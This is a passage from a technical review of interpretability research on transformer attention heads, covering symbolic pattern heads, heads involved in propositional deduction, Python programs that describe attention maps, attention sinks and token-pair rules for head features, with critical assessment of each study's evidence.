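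Yang and colleagues instead call a mechanism symbolic if its variables are independent of the values they stand for and can serve as pointers to those values. The evidence for both properties is good, though the independence is imperfect. The outputs of symbol abstraction heads still contain some information about the token, and when the model answers incorrectly, the outputs of symbolic induction heads match the roles less closely (0.49, against 0.63 for correct answers). In an earlier version of the paper, Yang and colleagues wrote that the model more likely implements an approximate version of their three stages than an exact one.

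In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue that symbolic systems describe the problem to be solved, while neural networks approximate the solution. On this view, researchers can use the word "symbolic" without claiming that a network contains exact symbols. ABA and ABB clearly describe the problem in this sense. But Griffiths and colleagues also say researchers still need a better account of when one system implements another.

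The larger problem is that the prompts vary which tokens fill the roles A and B but not the positions of those roles in the incomplete example, where A is always the first item and B the second. For the retrieval stage, "copy the first item" therefore predicts the same answers, attention and patching effects as "find the value of A".

Yang and colleagues separated role from place in one test of the symbolic induction heads, using the longer patterns AABA, ABCB and ABCC. The queries and keys matched an item's place in the example (0.63 and 0.73) better than the role of the item before it (0.33 and 0.29). Yang and colleagues point out that tracking places could help a head handle more complex patterns. But tracking places is a more modest ability than working with variables that can occur anywhere.

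A stricter test would use the rule "repeat the odd one out". Under this rule, "iac ilege ilege" is followed by "iac", "ptest yi ptest" by "yi", and "ks ks ixe" by "ixe". The odd one out is in a different position each time, so copying from a fixed position fails. A competing rule would repeat the item that occurs twice, so "ks ks ixe" would be followed by "ks". If patching a head between prompts for these two rules switched the answer between "ixe" and "ks", that head would be carrying information about a role that doesn't depend on a specific token or position.

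## Propositional deduction: heads chosen by score and heads found by intervention

The ABA and ABB prompts require the model to infer a pattern from examples. In a deduction task, the prompt states the facts and rules, and the model has to draw the conclusion. To find the heads involved in deduction, one team scored every head on how well it separates true statements from false ones. Other teams changed the prompt or a head's activity and measured the effect on the answer. They found heads that carry out steps, such as locating the right rule, but did not find a separate head for each rule of logic.

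### Choosing heads by their query-key scores

Tulchinskii and colleagues tested pretrained models, most of them also instruction-tuned, on questions about invented categories. For example, a model is told that Polly is an impus, all impuses are shumpuses, all shumpuses are numpuses, all numpuses are zumpuses, and no zumpus is opaque. It has to judge the statement "Polly is opaque", which is false.

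For a statement *s* and a possible answer *a*, which is either "true" or "false", the QK-score of a head is

$$S(a) = q_a \cdot k_s$$

Here $q_a$ is the head's query at the answer word and $k_s$ is its key at the line break after the statement. If the score is 7 for "true" and 4 for "false", the head predicts "true". The calculation leaves out the model's positional encoding. One run of the model gives the scores of all its heads.

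Tulchinskii and colleagues chose the head that made the most correct predictions on 600 calibration questions, half of which had the answer "true". They then tested it on at least 2,700 other questions. They used equal numbers of statements with and without "not", and paired each statement with its negation, so detecting "not" alone would not improve a head's score.

They recommend at least about 400 calibration questions, because a small set would favour heads that scored well by chance. If the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B all gave independent random answers, the best of them would get about 66% right on 100 questions, but only about 57% on 600.

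The questions come in two sets. The first requires only modus ponens, applied one to five times. The second mixes six rules of inference: modus ponens, joining two facts with "and", separating facts joined with "and", weakening a fact with "or", reasoning by cases from an "or", and proof by contradiction. In the table, depth is the number of rule applications. Each cell gives the best head's accuracy, then the accuracy of the model's own answers, in percent.

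| Model | Rules | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, pretrained only | Modus ponens | 90.9 / 86.3 | 84.7 / 66.1 | 82.2 / 61.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, pretrained only | All six | 72.2 / 60.2 | 69.5 / 55.2 | 67.7 / 50.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Modus ponens | 98.8 / 98.4 | 91.9 / 94.7 | 86.8 / 87.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | All six | 80.8 / 68.5 | 71.9 / 58.5 | 70.5 / 57.3 |
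| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Modus ponens | 100.0 / 99.9 | 99.5 / 97.8 | 99.2 / 85.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | All six | 95.4 / 92.7 | 86.0 / 82.6 | 81.0 / 77.1 |

The best head usually beats the model, though not on the longer modus ponens chains in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The comparison favours the head, because the researchers chose it using 600 labelled questions, while the model answered without any examples. Still, the result suggests that the model contains information about the right answer that doesn't always reach the output.

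#### Whether the two rule sets share heads

Tulchinskii and colleagues chose the best head separately for each rule set and depth. They also looked for heads that ranked in the top ten in many of these settings, and selected five per model for further tests. They didn't quantify the overlap in high-ranking heads between the two rule sets.

Even a large overlap would be hard to interpret, because the second set includes modus ponens. A head useful only for modus ponens could score well on both sets. The researchers point out that some heads may specialise in particular rules of inference, and that testing this would require more rule sets.

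The results on other data sets are a reason for caution. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, head 26 of layer 22 scored 55–74% on English sentences about people and their qualities, where the model itself scored 45–52%. On a third data set, with 13 rules of inference and yes-or-no questions, the same head scored only 51–54%. Head 12 of layer 21 scored 77% on the one-step questions of the third data set but at most 52% on the sentences about people.

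Head 16 of layer 22 was among the best heads for the invented categories, but on the sentences about people it was right only 24–34% of the time. Tulchinskii and colleagues call heads that consistently give the wrong answer "inverse-logic" heads. If this head tracked validity with the sign reversed, though, it should be wrong on both data sets. Because it was right on the invented categories, it probably tracks something else that correlates with true statements there and with false ones in the sentences about people.

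#### What the score leaves open

In the paper's example prompts, the word "true" occurs only in the instruction before the statement and as the answer after it. The head can't attend from the instruction to the statement, which comes later, and it can attend from the answer to the statement only after the model has produced the answer. The match between query and key therefore doesn't seem to be a step in producing the answer, although the same head may do related work at other positions.

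Tulchinskii and colleagues tested whether Llama-3-8B needs these heads by setting their outputs to zero. On one-step modus ponens, removing the ten best heads lowered accuracy from 86.3% to 81.4%, compared with an average of 84.7% after removing ten random heads. On three-step problems, removing the ten best heads raised accuracy from 66.1% to 70.6%, but removing the twenty best lowered it to 58.0%.

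Removing the heads barely changed accuracy on one-step problems with one irrelevant statement added, which fell from 74.0% to 73.4%. The 74.0% figure is in the paper's appendix. The main text instead gives a drop from 86.3% to 73.4%, the largest it reports, but 86.3% is the accuracy on problems without the irrelevant statement.

On the six rules, removing the ten best heads raised accuracy at depth 1 from 60.2% to 63.8%. Tulchinskii and colleagues suggest that skills such as applying rules and ignoring irrelevant statements may conflict. But Llama-3-8B gets only 51–60% of these questions right, which leaves little room for an ablation to lower accuracy. The test is most informative about modus ponens, where the effects are small and inconsistent.

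Many of the best heads in Llama-3-8B were the same before and after instruction tuning, but others predicted the answer in only one of the two versions. Tuning can therefore change which heads a researcher would select.

### A minimal problem with two rules

*A Implies B* (Hong, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) takes the other approach. The study uses problems small enough for the researchers to change one element at a time:

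- Rules: "A or B implies C" and "D implies E".
- Facts: A and D are true, and B is false.
- Question: is C true?

Four or six solved examples precede each problem and show the model how to write a short proof. Here the proof starts with "A is true", followed by the rule and the conclusion that C is true. The letters vary from problem to problem.

Hong and colleagues focus on the first letter of the proof. To get it right, the model has to find the rule that ends in C, check the facts about A and B, and choose the one that determines whether C is true before it writes anything. On problems with "or", the pretrained model Mistral-7B produced the right proof about 70% of the time, and the pretrained model Gemma-2-9B about 83%.

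For activation patching, the researchers change only the letter in the question, from C to E. The proof should now begin with D instead of A. They copy one head's activity from the run about E into the run about C and measure how far this moves the model from A towards D:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_C}{\Delta_E - \Delta_C}$$

Each Δ is the score for D minus the score for A, averaged over many problems. If Δ is −4 in the run about C, 4 in the run about E and −1 after the patch, the effect is 3/8, or about 0.38. An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means the model behaves as if the question had been about E.

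Only a few heads had a clear effect. The feed-forward networks had very little effect, except for the one in the first layer, which Hong and colleagues regard as part of how the model encodes each token.

### Four kinds of head

The researchers then patched the queries, keys and values of these heads separately and looked at where the heads attend. They distinguish four kinds of head, which the table describes for Gemma-2-9B, along with the share of attention that one head of each kind gives to its target. The shares exclude attention to the solved examples.

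| Kind | Position it works at | Target | Share | Number of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | The letter in the question | The end of the rule that concludes this letter | Over 85% | 4 |
| Rule-moving | The colon before the proof | The letter in the question | About 50% | 3 |
| Fact-processing | The colon before the proof | The relevant fact | About 60% | 4 |
| Decision | The colon before the proof | The letter that should begin the proof | About 80% | 2 |

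In the example, a rule-locating head at the question's "C" finds "A or B implies C" and stores information about this rule at the "C". A rule-moving head carries the information to the end of the prompt. Fact-processing heads use it to find "A is true", and a decision head then picks out the letter A.

Patching the parts of a head separately supports this account. The query matters for the rule-locating, fact-processing and decision heads because it determines where they attend. Only the value matters for the rule-moving heads, which attend to the same place whatever the question is but pick up different information there.

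Mistral-7B has 14 heads of the same four kinds. One of them counts as both a rule-locating and a fact-processing head, because it functions differently at the letter in the question and at the end of the prompt. Both models use their rule-locating and decision heads again when they write out the rule in the proof.

### Testing the heads together

The single-head patches are evidence that these heads are necessary. To test whether they are also sufficient, Hong and colleagues let only the selected heads respond to the actual question and fixed all other heads at their activity from the run on the alternative question. The table gives the resulting preference for the right letter as a share of the normal preference, so 1 means the preference is as strong as usual and −1 means an equally strong preference for the wrong letter.

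| Heads that respond to the actual question | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| All four kinds | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| All except rule-locating | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| All except rule-moving | −0.40 | −0.99 |
| All except fact-processing | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| All except decision | −1.11 | −0.89 |

Almost the whole preference returns with all four kinds of head, but most or all of it disappears if any one kind is missing. Separate contributions from 13 heads could hardly add up to this pattern, so the result is good evidence that the heads work as a chain.

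The test covers less than the phrase "sufficient to solve the problem" suggests. Both questions come with the same facts and rules, so the other heads can still supply information about these. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their claim to the part of the computation that depends on the question. The feed-forward networks also ran freely throughout the test.

Changing the question also compares A with D, which belong to different rules, so it doesn't test how the model chooses between A and B, the choice that depends on the meaning of "or". To test this, the researchers swapped the truth values of A and B, so that the proof should start with B. In Mistral-7B, patching the keys of one group of four heads, which includes two fact-processing heads, had an effect of 0.34. No other group had an effect close to this. Patching the query of one decision head had an effect of a little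 under 0.3. These results fit the proposed roles, but the effects are much weaker than those from changing the question.

Another test swaps the order of the two rules. The answer stays the same, but a rule-locating head needs to attend to a different position. Hong and colleagues copied only the rules' keys from the reordered prompt, which should make such a head attend to the wrong rule. In both models, the keys with the greatest effect belonged to rule-locating heads. This test is more specific than an ordinary ablation because it involves predicting what kind of mistake the patch will cause.

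#### Heads for "and" and "or"

Gemma-2-27B also has the four kinds of head, although some of its fact-processing heads influence the output without going through a decision head. Hong and colleagues also found two logical-operator heads there, which attend to the word "and" or "or" in the relevant rule. When A is true and B is false, changing "or" to "and" means the proof should start with "B is false". Patching these heads between the two versions strongly affected the first letter.

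These heads are the closest in the study to heads for particular rules, but the same two heads respond to both words, so they are better described as detecting which operator the rule contains. Hong and colleagues write that such heads don't seem to exist, or to matter much, in Gemma-2-9B. But they tested that smaller model only on problems with "or", where a head that distinguishes "and" from "or" would have no visible effect.

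### Eleven laws of logic, pooled

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of logic. Its 20,000 pairs of questions represent 11 laws, including De Morgan's law, by which "not A or not B" means the same as "not both A and B". In a typical prompt, A is true, B is false, and the model must give the value of "not A or not B". Some prompts define a new letter first, which adds a second step.

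The four models examined were Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. In all four, disrupting the facts did the most damage in early layers, disrupting the expression in middle layers and disrupting the question in late layers. This order of layers was the same when the expression came before the facts in the prompt, so it doesn't merely reflect the order of the text.

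Chen and colleagues then ranked the heads by how much the right answer suffered when they replaced a head's output with its average. They assigned each of the top heads to one of three roles:

- Splitting heads, mostly in early layers, attend to the commas between parts of the prompt.
- Transmission heads, mostly in middle layers, gather information within one part and pass it to the part's last token.
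- Fact-retrieval heads, mostly in middle and late layers, look back from the expression or question to the words "True" and "False".

A formula assigns the roles using six statistics of a head's attention. For fact-retrieval heads it is

$$f + 0.20\,(t - i) - 0.15\,b + 0.08\,s - 0.10\,e$$

*f* measures attention to facts, *i* attention within the same clause and *b* attention to boundaries. *t* measures how much attention goes to a single token, *e* how spread out the attention is and *s* how stable the pattern is across samples. The other two roles have similar formulas, and a head gets the role for which it scores highest. In Qwen3-8B, 370 of the 1,152 heads received a role when the facts came first. Hong and colleagues selected only a handful of heads, a far smaller share.

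Chen and colleagues removed the top heads for each role in Qwen3-14B. The next table shows how much each removal changed the gap between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers.

| Heads removed | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-retrieval | −0.24 | −0.37 | −0.58 | −0.74 |
| Transmission | −0.34 | −0.43 | −0.51 | −0.72 |
| Splitting | −0.09 | −0.14 | −0.21 | −0.39 |
| Random heads without a role | +0.02 | +0.03 | +0.05 | +0.04 |

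The large contrast with random heads is partly due to how the heads were selected. Heads received a role only if removing them had already hurt performance, and the random heads came from the rest. The comparison therefore confirms that the selected heads matter on new questions, but it doesn't test whether they perform their assigned roles.

The results for Llama and Mistral are less clear. In Llama, removing eight heads of any role reduced accuracy from about 60% to 55%, and removing more had little further effect. In Mistral, removing random heads also caused severe damage. For all four models, the analysis covers only pairs in which the model answered both versions correctly. With the facts first, that was about 75% of pairs for the Qwen3 models, but only 35–38% for Llama and Mistral.

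### Heads named from attention maps

*Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) studies models that write out their reasoning. The prompts number the rules and show the model how to keep a list of the facts derived so far. For example, if the list contains "Gary is round" and rule 14 is that round things are red, the model writes that it applies rule 14 and adds "Gary is red" to the list.

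The researchers looked at attention maps from the last layer of Qwen3-8B as it worked through one such problem, and named three kinds of head. Anchor heads attend mainly to the current token. Aggregation heads attend from many later tokens back to a derived fact. Copy heads attend from each word of a repeated fact to the matching word of the original.

To find similar heads automatically, Nguyen and colleagues measure the shape of each attention map. They mark every attention weight above a threshold, 0.04 by default, and calculate the share of marked weights for which the next token also attends strongly to the next position. A high score means that the map contains diagonal lines. Both anchor and copy heads produce such lines, but so would a head that always attends to the previous token, in any kind of text. Because the score measures only geometry, a high value doesn't show that a head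 has the logical function its name suggests.

The intervention is meant to help the model connect each rule number to the rule it stands for. In heads with a diagonal score above 0.3, it strengthens attention from a rule's number to that rule's text and blocks attention from the number to other rules. On ProofWriter, a set of deduction problems with up to five steps, Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 79.7% to 82.5%, a gain of 17 questions out of 600. The accuracy of Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, stayed at 76.3%.

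Even a large gain would not confirm that the heads do what their names suggest, because the intervention changes what the heads do instead of testing what they already do. Applying it to every head also improved the two 32-billion-parameter models. Nguyen and colleagues prefer to apply it only to anchor and copy heads because the gains were more consistent across models and the change affects only 7–20% of the heads.

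### Three decisions in each step of reasoning

A later study by the same team, *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026), contains the causal tests that this one lacks. It begins with the tokens where a model is least confident as it writes, which turn out to be the ones that steer the reasoning. In each step, the model chooses a premise, decides whether it needs another, and chooses a rule.

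For each decision, the researchers found a set of heads, about 3% of the total, that act at the position where the model makes it. Copying the activity of these heads from an intact run into a corrupted one restored most of the normal behaviour, and corrupting them in an intact run largely removed it. These results are evidence that the heads are both sufficient and necessary for the decision.

The heads that read the facts and rules from the prompt are in earlier layers, and their contribution is more spread out. The 3% can't do the task alone, because their choice depends on information from many other heads.

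Nguyen and colleagues also looked for heads that respond to the overall strategy, such as the order in which the solved examples explore the possible steps. They found some, but the effect was weaker and varied between models and prompts. The choice of the next rule is apparently easier to trace to particular heads than a plan for the whole proof.

### Heads for steps and heads for rules

In all the patching studies, the identified heads find a rule, move information, read the facts or make a choice, whatever rule the prompt contains. None of the studies reports separate heads for modus ponens and reasoning by cases.

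The design of the tasks accounts for some of this. Hong and colleagues use random letters in their problems, so no head could have learned "A or B implies C" as a rule of its own during pretraining. The numbered rules in ProofWriter also change from problem to problem. A model can deal with such rules only by looking them up, which is a step in solving the problem.

A head for a general rule of inference is more plausible, but these studies were not well suited to finding one. Chen and colleagues used questions on 11 laws and ranked the heads by their average effect across all of them. A head that mattered only for De Morgan's law would affect about one question in eleven. Its average effect would be about an eleventh of that of a head that mattered equally for every law, so it could easily miss the selection. If it were selected, the formula would still label it as splitting, transmission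 or fact-retrieval, because those are the only labels available.

Their questions may not require separate laws, because anyone who knows what "and", "or" and "not" mean can work out "not A or not B" without De Morgan's law. But the models' accuracy does differ between types of question. Qwen3-8B correctly answered 99.8% of the questions about swapping the two sides of an "and" or "or", but only 64% of those about "A and not A". Ranking the heads separately for each law would show whether different heads are responsible for this difference.

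The QK-score could help answer the same question. The data set with 13 rules of inference has 100 one-step questions for each rule, so a researcher could calculate every head's accuracy on every rule. Tulchinskii and colleagues report accuracy only by depth. With 100 questions per rule, the highest-scoring head would often rank first by chance, so the researcher would need several hundred more questions for each rule. The results could show whether a head predicts validity under all the rules or only some.

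The score could not show that a head locates a rule or reads a fact, because it compares only the answer word with the end of the statement. By that point, earlier heads may already have combined the facts and rules. A researcher could instead compare, for example, the query at the letter in the question with the key at the end of each rule. A head that scores the right rule highest would be a candidate rule-locating head, which the researcher could test by swapping the order of the rules.

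Rule-moving heads would escape even this version of the score, because only their values change with the question.

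## Programs and token rules that describe a head

A label such as "rule-locating", which a person gives a head after studying it, is hard to test because it doesn't specify what the head will do on a new text. Two studies of pretrained models use descriptions that a computer can check. Hayes and colleagues write Python programs to predict where a head attends. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) write rules about pairs of words to predict what a head outputs.

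### Programs that reproduce attention maps

Hayes and colleagues studied GPT-2, TinyLlama-1.1B, Llama-3.2-3B and BERT-base. Their method has three steps:

1. Run the model on randomly chosen texts and record a head's attention map. The map has a row for each token that reads and a column for each token it could read from.
2. Give a summary of these maps to another language model, and ask it for Python programs that produce the same maps from the text alone.
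3. Run the programs on new texts and rank them by how closely their maps match the head's.

A program might make every token attend to the most recent full stop, or to the first token if there is no full stop yet. The programs written for different heads form a library of fewer than 1,000, and each head gets the program from the library that fits it best.

The measure of fit is intersection over union. For two tables of weights, *A* for the head and *Â* for the program, it compares the tables entry by entry, adds up the smaller values, and divides by the sum of the larger ones:

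$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}$$

Here is an invented head on a text of three tokens, next to a program that always attends to the first token:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.9&0.1&0\\0.6&0.3&0.1\end{pmatrix}\qquad \hat A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\1&0&0\\1&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The smaller values sum to 1 + 0.9 + 0.6 = 2.5 and the larger ones to 1 + 1.1 + 1.4 = 3.5, so the score is 2.5/3.5, or about 71%. The first row matches automatically, because the first token in a left-to-right model can attend only to itself.

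On TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, the best programs scored an average of 69% for the heads of GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B. An appendix gives lower averages of 61% and 67%, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution. Since the weights in each row sum to 1, a score of 74% means the program puts about 85% of the attention where the head does.

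Scores varied widely around the averages. A substantial fraction of heads scored below 40%, and Hayes and colleagues write that they haven't fully characterised any model's heads. BERT had the worst matches. Hayes and colleagues suggest that its task of filling in hidden words using context from both sides requires more varied and abstract programs. Left-to-right models may also be easier to match because a program gets every later token right by giving it no attention.

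### Programs written for other heads

For 138 of GPT-2's 144 heads (95.8%), a program written for another head fitted better than the head's own. The same was true for 703 of TinyLlama's 704 heads (99.9%). Hayes and colleagues didn't make this comparison for Llama-3B.

If each head contributed one program and the programs were ranked at random, a head's own program would come first for about one head per model. TinyLlama's result is no better than that, and GPT-2's is only a little better.

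One explanation is that the language model writes poor programs. It receives only a summary of the maps, so a program it writes for one head may happen to fit another better. In that case, a large library makes up for the poor programs, and we learn little about the heads from the result.

Many heads behave alike. In Llama-3B, a few programs recur as the best fit across nearly all layers. Hayes and colleagues point out that heads with the same program can still differ substantially. For example, many heads attend mainly to the first token but occasionally do something else.

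The score can't reflect such differences well. Suppose a second head has the same map as the invented head above, except that the last row is 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Apart from the first token, the two heads attend most to different tokens, but the program that always attends to the first token scores 71% for both.

A program can fit a head well without being the only good description of it. A larger library might contain a program that fits better and has a different meaning. The gap between the best and second-best programs would be more informative than the best score alone. If the gap is small, the next step is to find texts on which the two programs disagree. For example, a program that attends to the nearest noun and one that attends to the subject make the same prediction for "laughed" in "The girl laughed" but different predictions in "The girl with the dogs laughed". Simple stories probably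 contain few sentences like the second.

### Replacing heads with programs

To test whether the programs capture the attention patterns that a model's predictions depend on, Hayes and colleagues replaced the attention weights of the best-matched heads with the programs' weights. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by an average of 16% across GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B. Perplexity measures the uncertainty of a model's next-token predictions, and a perplexity of 10 is equivalent to choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. A 16% rise adds about 0.21 bits of surprisal per token.

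This is a small effect for replacing so many heads, but which heads are replaced matters more than how many. In Ryu's study of GPT-2, removing a single first-layer head raised surprisal by 1.8 bits per token on a different text. A quarter of GPT-2's heads is 36, and the 36 that are easiest to describe may matter less.

In the first of two controls, Hayes and colleagues replaced heads with programs from the wrong category, such as a program about position where a program about language fit best. This control checks whether the content of the program matters. But the right program may do better only because the wrong one is unusually harmful, since it makes the head copy information from irrelevant tokens.

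The second control, setting the same heads to zero, is more demanding. TinyLlama's programs did no better than zeroing for the first quarter of the heads, which are the easiest to match. The replacement test therefore provides no evidence that those programs describe anything the model uses.

Hayes and colleagues also tested the models on question-answering benchmarks. When they replaced relatively few heads, performance held up, and some models improved slightly. They suggest that this may resemble pruning, in which removing unhelpful parts of a network does no harm or even helps. They nevertheless conclude that their method almost completely captures the functional role of up to 30–40% of heads. This conclusion is too strong for heads that the model can do without.

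### Why idle heads are easy to describe

An attention sink is a token, such as the start marker, that takes up a head's unneeded attention. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares 12 ways of scoring whether a head is inactive. A head can be inactive because it puts nearly all its attention on a sink whose value vector is close to zero, so it has almost nothing to copy.

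*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) expresses this as a formula. If the first token, numbered 0, has a value of about zero, then the head's output at position *i* is

$$o_i \approx (1 - a_{i0})\Big(\sum_{j\ge 1}\tilde a_{ij}\,v_j\Big)W_O$$

where $\tilde a_{ij}$ is the attention on each other token, rescaled so that these weights sum to 1. The factor $1 - a_{i0}$ works like a volume control. If a head puts 90% of its attention on the first token, its output is a tenth as large as it would be without the sink.

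On such a head, the program "always attend to the first token" would score 0.9/1.1, or about 82%, which is above the average for every model that Hayes and colleagues studied. But under the program, $a_{i0}$ is 1, so the factor is 0 and the head outputs almost nothing. Replacing the head with this program is nearly the same as deleting it. This is a likely explanation for the TinyLlama result, especially since programs about the first token dominate that model's early layers.

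It also means that a program can match most of a head's attention and miss everything useful, because any useful attention is in the remaining 10%. A stricter score would drop the first column and rescale the rest before comparing the two maps. In the invented example, the last row would become 0.75 and 0.25, and a program would have to predict that split to score well.

The remaining 10% matters in some heads but not in others. Sok and colleagues found that in deeper layers, heads with more attention on the first token were generally less necessary for answering exam questions. A sink may also do more than reduce a head's output. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) argues that in models that handle several kinds of input, such as sound and text, the sink adds nearly the same vector to every token's output. Turning the heads' outputs towards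 this shared vector improved performance.

Setting a head to zero removes this shared vector, but a program that attends to the first token keeps it. Such a program could therefore do better than deletion without describing anything the head reads. Giving every replaced head the same first-token program would control for this, because any advantage the individual programs had over that baseline would have to come from their details.

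Some heads in the bracket models predicted behaviour without causing it. Here the program predicts only the head's attention, and the head may have little effect on the model's behaviour.

### Rules about pairs of tokens

An attention map doesn't show what a head copies, so Friedman and colleagues also describe features of the head's output. A feature is a direction in a vector that stands for something specific, such as "the next word may be 'English'". They find features with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite a vector as a sum of a few features from a long list. They trained one with 2,048 features for each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, and used an existing list of 24,576 features for the vectors that the heads read.

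The paper illustrates three kinds of rule with sentences about Canada:

| Kind of rule | Example | Effect on the feature for "English" |
|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | A Canadian city, then "speak" later on | Raises it |
| Absence | "Montreal", then "speak" later on | Suppresses it |
| Counting | More cities like Toronto than mentions of "Montreal", then "speak" | Raises it |

A skip-gram is a pair of tokens in a fixed order with any number of other tokens in between. In "People in Toronto, Vancouver, and Montreal speak", Toronto and Vancouver count towards "English" and Montreal counts against it, so the counting rule predicts "English".

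All three kinds follow from the same calculation. The strength of an output feature at a given position is

$$\max\Big(0,\; \sum_i a_i \sum_k f_k(i)\, V_k\Big)$$

Here $a_i$ is the attention on token *i*, and $f_k(i)$ is how strongly that token has input feature *k*. The value score $V_k$ measures how much feature *k* raises or lowers the output feature. Each pair of features also has an attention score, which determines how much "speak", for example, attends to "Canada". A pair with a high attention score gives a skip-gram rule if the value score is positive and an absence rule if it is negative.

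With 24,576 input features there are about 604 million possible pairs, so Friedman and colleagues consider only some of them. For each output feature, they take the 100 input features with the highest value scores, then the 100 features that attend most strongly to each of those. They rank the resulting 10,000 pairs either by multiplying the two scores or by estimating from a small set of texts how much each pair affects the output feature. Multiplying the scores requires only the model's weights.

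For one feature in GPT-2's first layer, the highest-ranked pair is "If" followed by "then", and this rule accounts for most of what the feature does. Another feature responds to texts about cars. Its rules pair "vehicle", "vehicles" or "truck" with later words such as "cruise", "accelerate", "sober" and "seat". The full list of rules describes the feature, which should become active if any of them applies. Correlating the feature with each rule separately would produce many partial matches, another case of soft correlation.

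A skip-gram such as "father" followed by "brother" still doesn't express the uncle rule because, like the threshold unit in the kinship example, it doesn't check that the two facts share a person.

### How well the rules predict

Friedman and colleagues tested the skip-gram rules on 100 randomly chosen features per head. For each feature, they collected the texts on which it was most active and an equal number of random texts on which it was inactive. They then used the rules to predict whether the feature was active on each text. About 100 skip-grams were enough to describe most features well. Estimating importance from texts identified more of the active cases with fewer rules than using the weights alone, but it also produced more false positives.

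The test is fairly easy. Half of the examples are active, so a rule that always predicted "active" would have an F1 of 0.67. The negative examples are random, so few of them closely resemble the positive ones. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that this makes false alarms less visible than in a test with more near misses. For instance, a skip-gram rule for car texts will rarely predict "active" on a random text about cooking.

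In higher layers, the rules did worse and more were needed. One suspected cause is that the list of input features divides up the vectors in a way that doesn't suit some heads, so describing those heads takes many overlapping pairs.

Rules about actual words also get longer with depth for a separate reason. In the first layer, each vector a head reads stands for a single token, so a pair of features translates directly into a pair of tokens. In the second layer, a head reads features that earlier heads computed from several tokens. Describing its behaviour in words means substituting in the earlier rules, which produces patterns such as "*a*, then *b*, then *c*". If each feature in a pair takes 100 skip-grams to describe, the pair expands into as many as 10,000 combinations. Feed-forward networks add further steps that the rules leave out.

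### How a distractor hides a rule

One feature in GPT-2's first layer is normally active at the end of a web address, when "com" comes after "://". But "twitter" in the address suppresses the feature. Friedman and colleagues call "twitter" a distractor because it draws attention away from "://".

The value score is 0.119 for "://" and −0.007 for "twitter", so "twitter" barely reduces the feature directly. Suppose "com" puts 60% of its attention on "://" in an ordinary address, but puts 60% on "twitter" and only 20% on "://" when "twitter" is present. If both input features have a strength of 1, the total falls from 0.071 to 0.020, and the lost attention to "://" accounts for more than 90% of the drop.

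A simple correlation can miss this completely. Take 1,000 invented texts:

| Text | Number | Activity of the feature |
|---|---|---|
| No web address | 500 | 0 |
| Web address without "twitter" | 400 | 1 |
| Web address with "twitter" | 100 | 0.5 |

Across all the texts, the feature's activity has a correlation of 0.95 with web addresses and 0.04 with "twitter". These correlations make the skip-gram look like a nearly complete description and "twitter" look irrelevant, although "twitter" halves the activity. Its correlation is near zero because it occurs only in web addresses, which raise the activity and offset the reduction. Comparing web addresses with and without "twitter" reveals the effect.

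A distractor can also make the main rule look weak. Suppose that "twitter" suppressed the feature completely and occurred in 400 of the 500 web addresses. The correlation between the feature and web addresses would then be only 0.33, even though the skip-gram works every time "twitter" is absent. Researchers often look at the texts that activate a feature most, but texts with a distractor are unlikely to be among them.

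For each output feature, Friedman and colleagues took the best pair and searched for a distractor, which is another input feature with a higher attention score and a negative value score. They found a distractor for more than a quarter of output features in the first layer and for a majority overall. These figures probably overstate how many absence rules matter, because one of the 24,576 candidates may meet both conditions by chance, and even a value score of −0.007 counts as negative.

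Their results on texts are better evidence. Between 5% and 25% of the examples that contained a skip-gram also contained its distractor, and the output feature was less active in those examples on average. For first-layer features, the researchers also added a distractor word to the beginning of texts that contained the skip-gram. This reduced the feature's activity, and each additional copy of the word reduced it further. They don't report the effect of adding an unrelated word, which would show how much of the reduction comes from any extra token taking up attention.

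### Counting with attention

A head can count how often a word occurs by using the start-of-text marker as an attention sink, even though its attention weights always sum to 1. Suppose the marker and each occurrence of the word have the same query-key score, and all other tokens have scores low enough to ignore. One occurrence then gets 1/2 of the attention, two together get 2/3, and three get 3/4, with the rest going to the marker. If the marker's value vector is close to zero, the head's output grows with the number of occurrences, though by less each time.

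Friedman and colleagues found a feature in GPT-2's first layer that seems to count the word "games". Among the texts that activated it most, one with four occurrences had an activation of 0.79, one with three had 0.63, and two texts with two occurrences had 0.58 and 0.51. These are only a few examples, and the texts differ in other ways. A better test would vary the number of times "games" appears in otherwise identical texts.

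A head like this uses attention on the start marker in its calculation. A program that sent all the attention there could still score highly when the word is rare, but it would remove the count. This is another reason to test a description on inputs where the head should do something unusual, rather than on average text.

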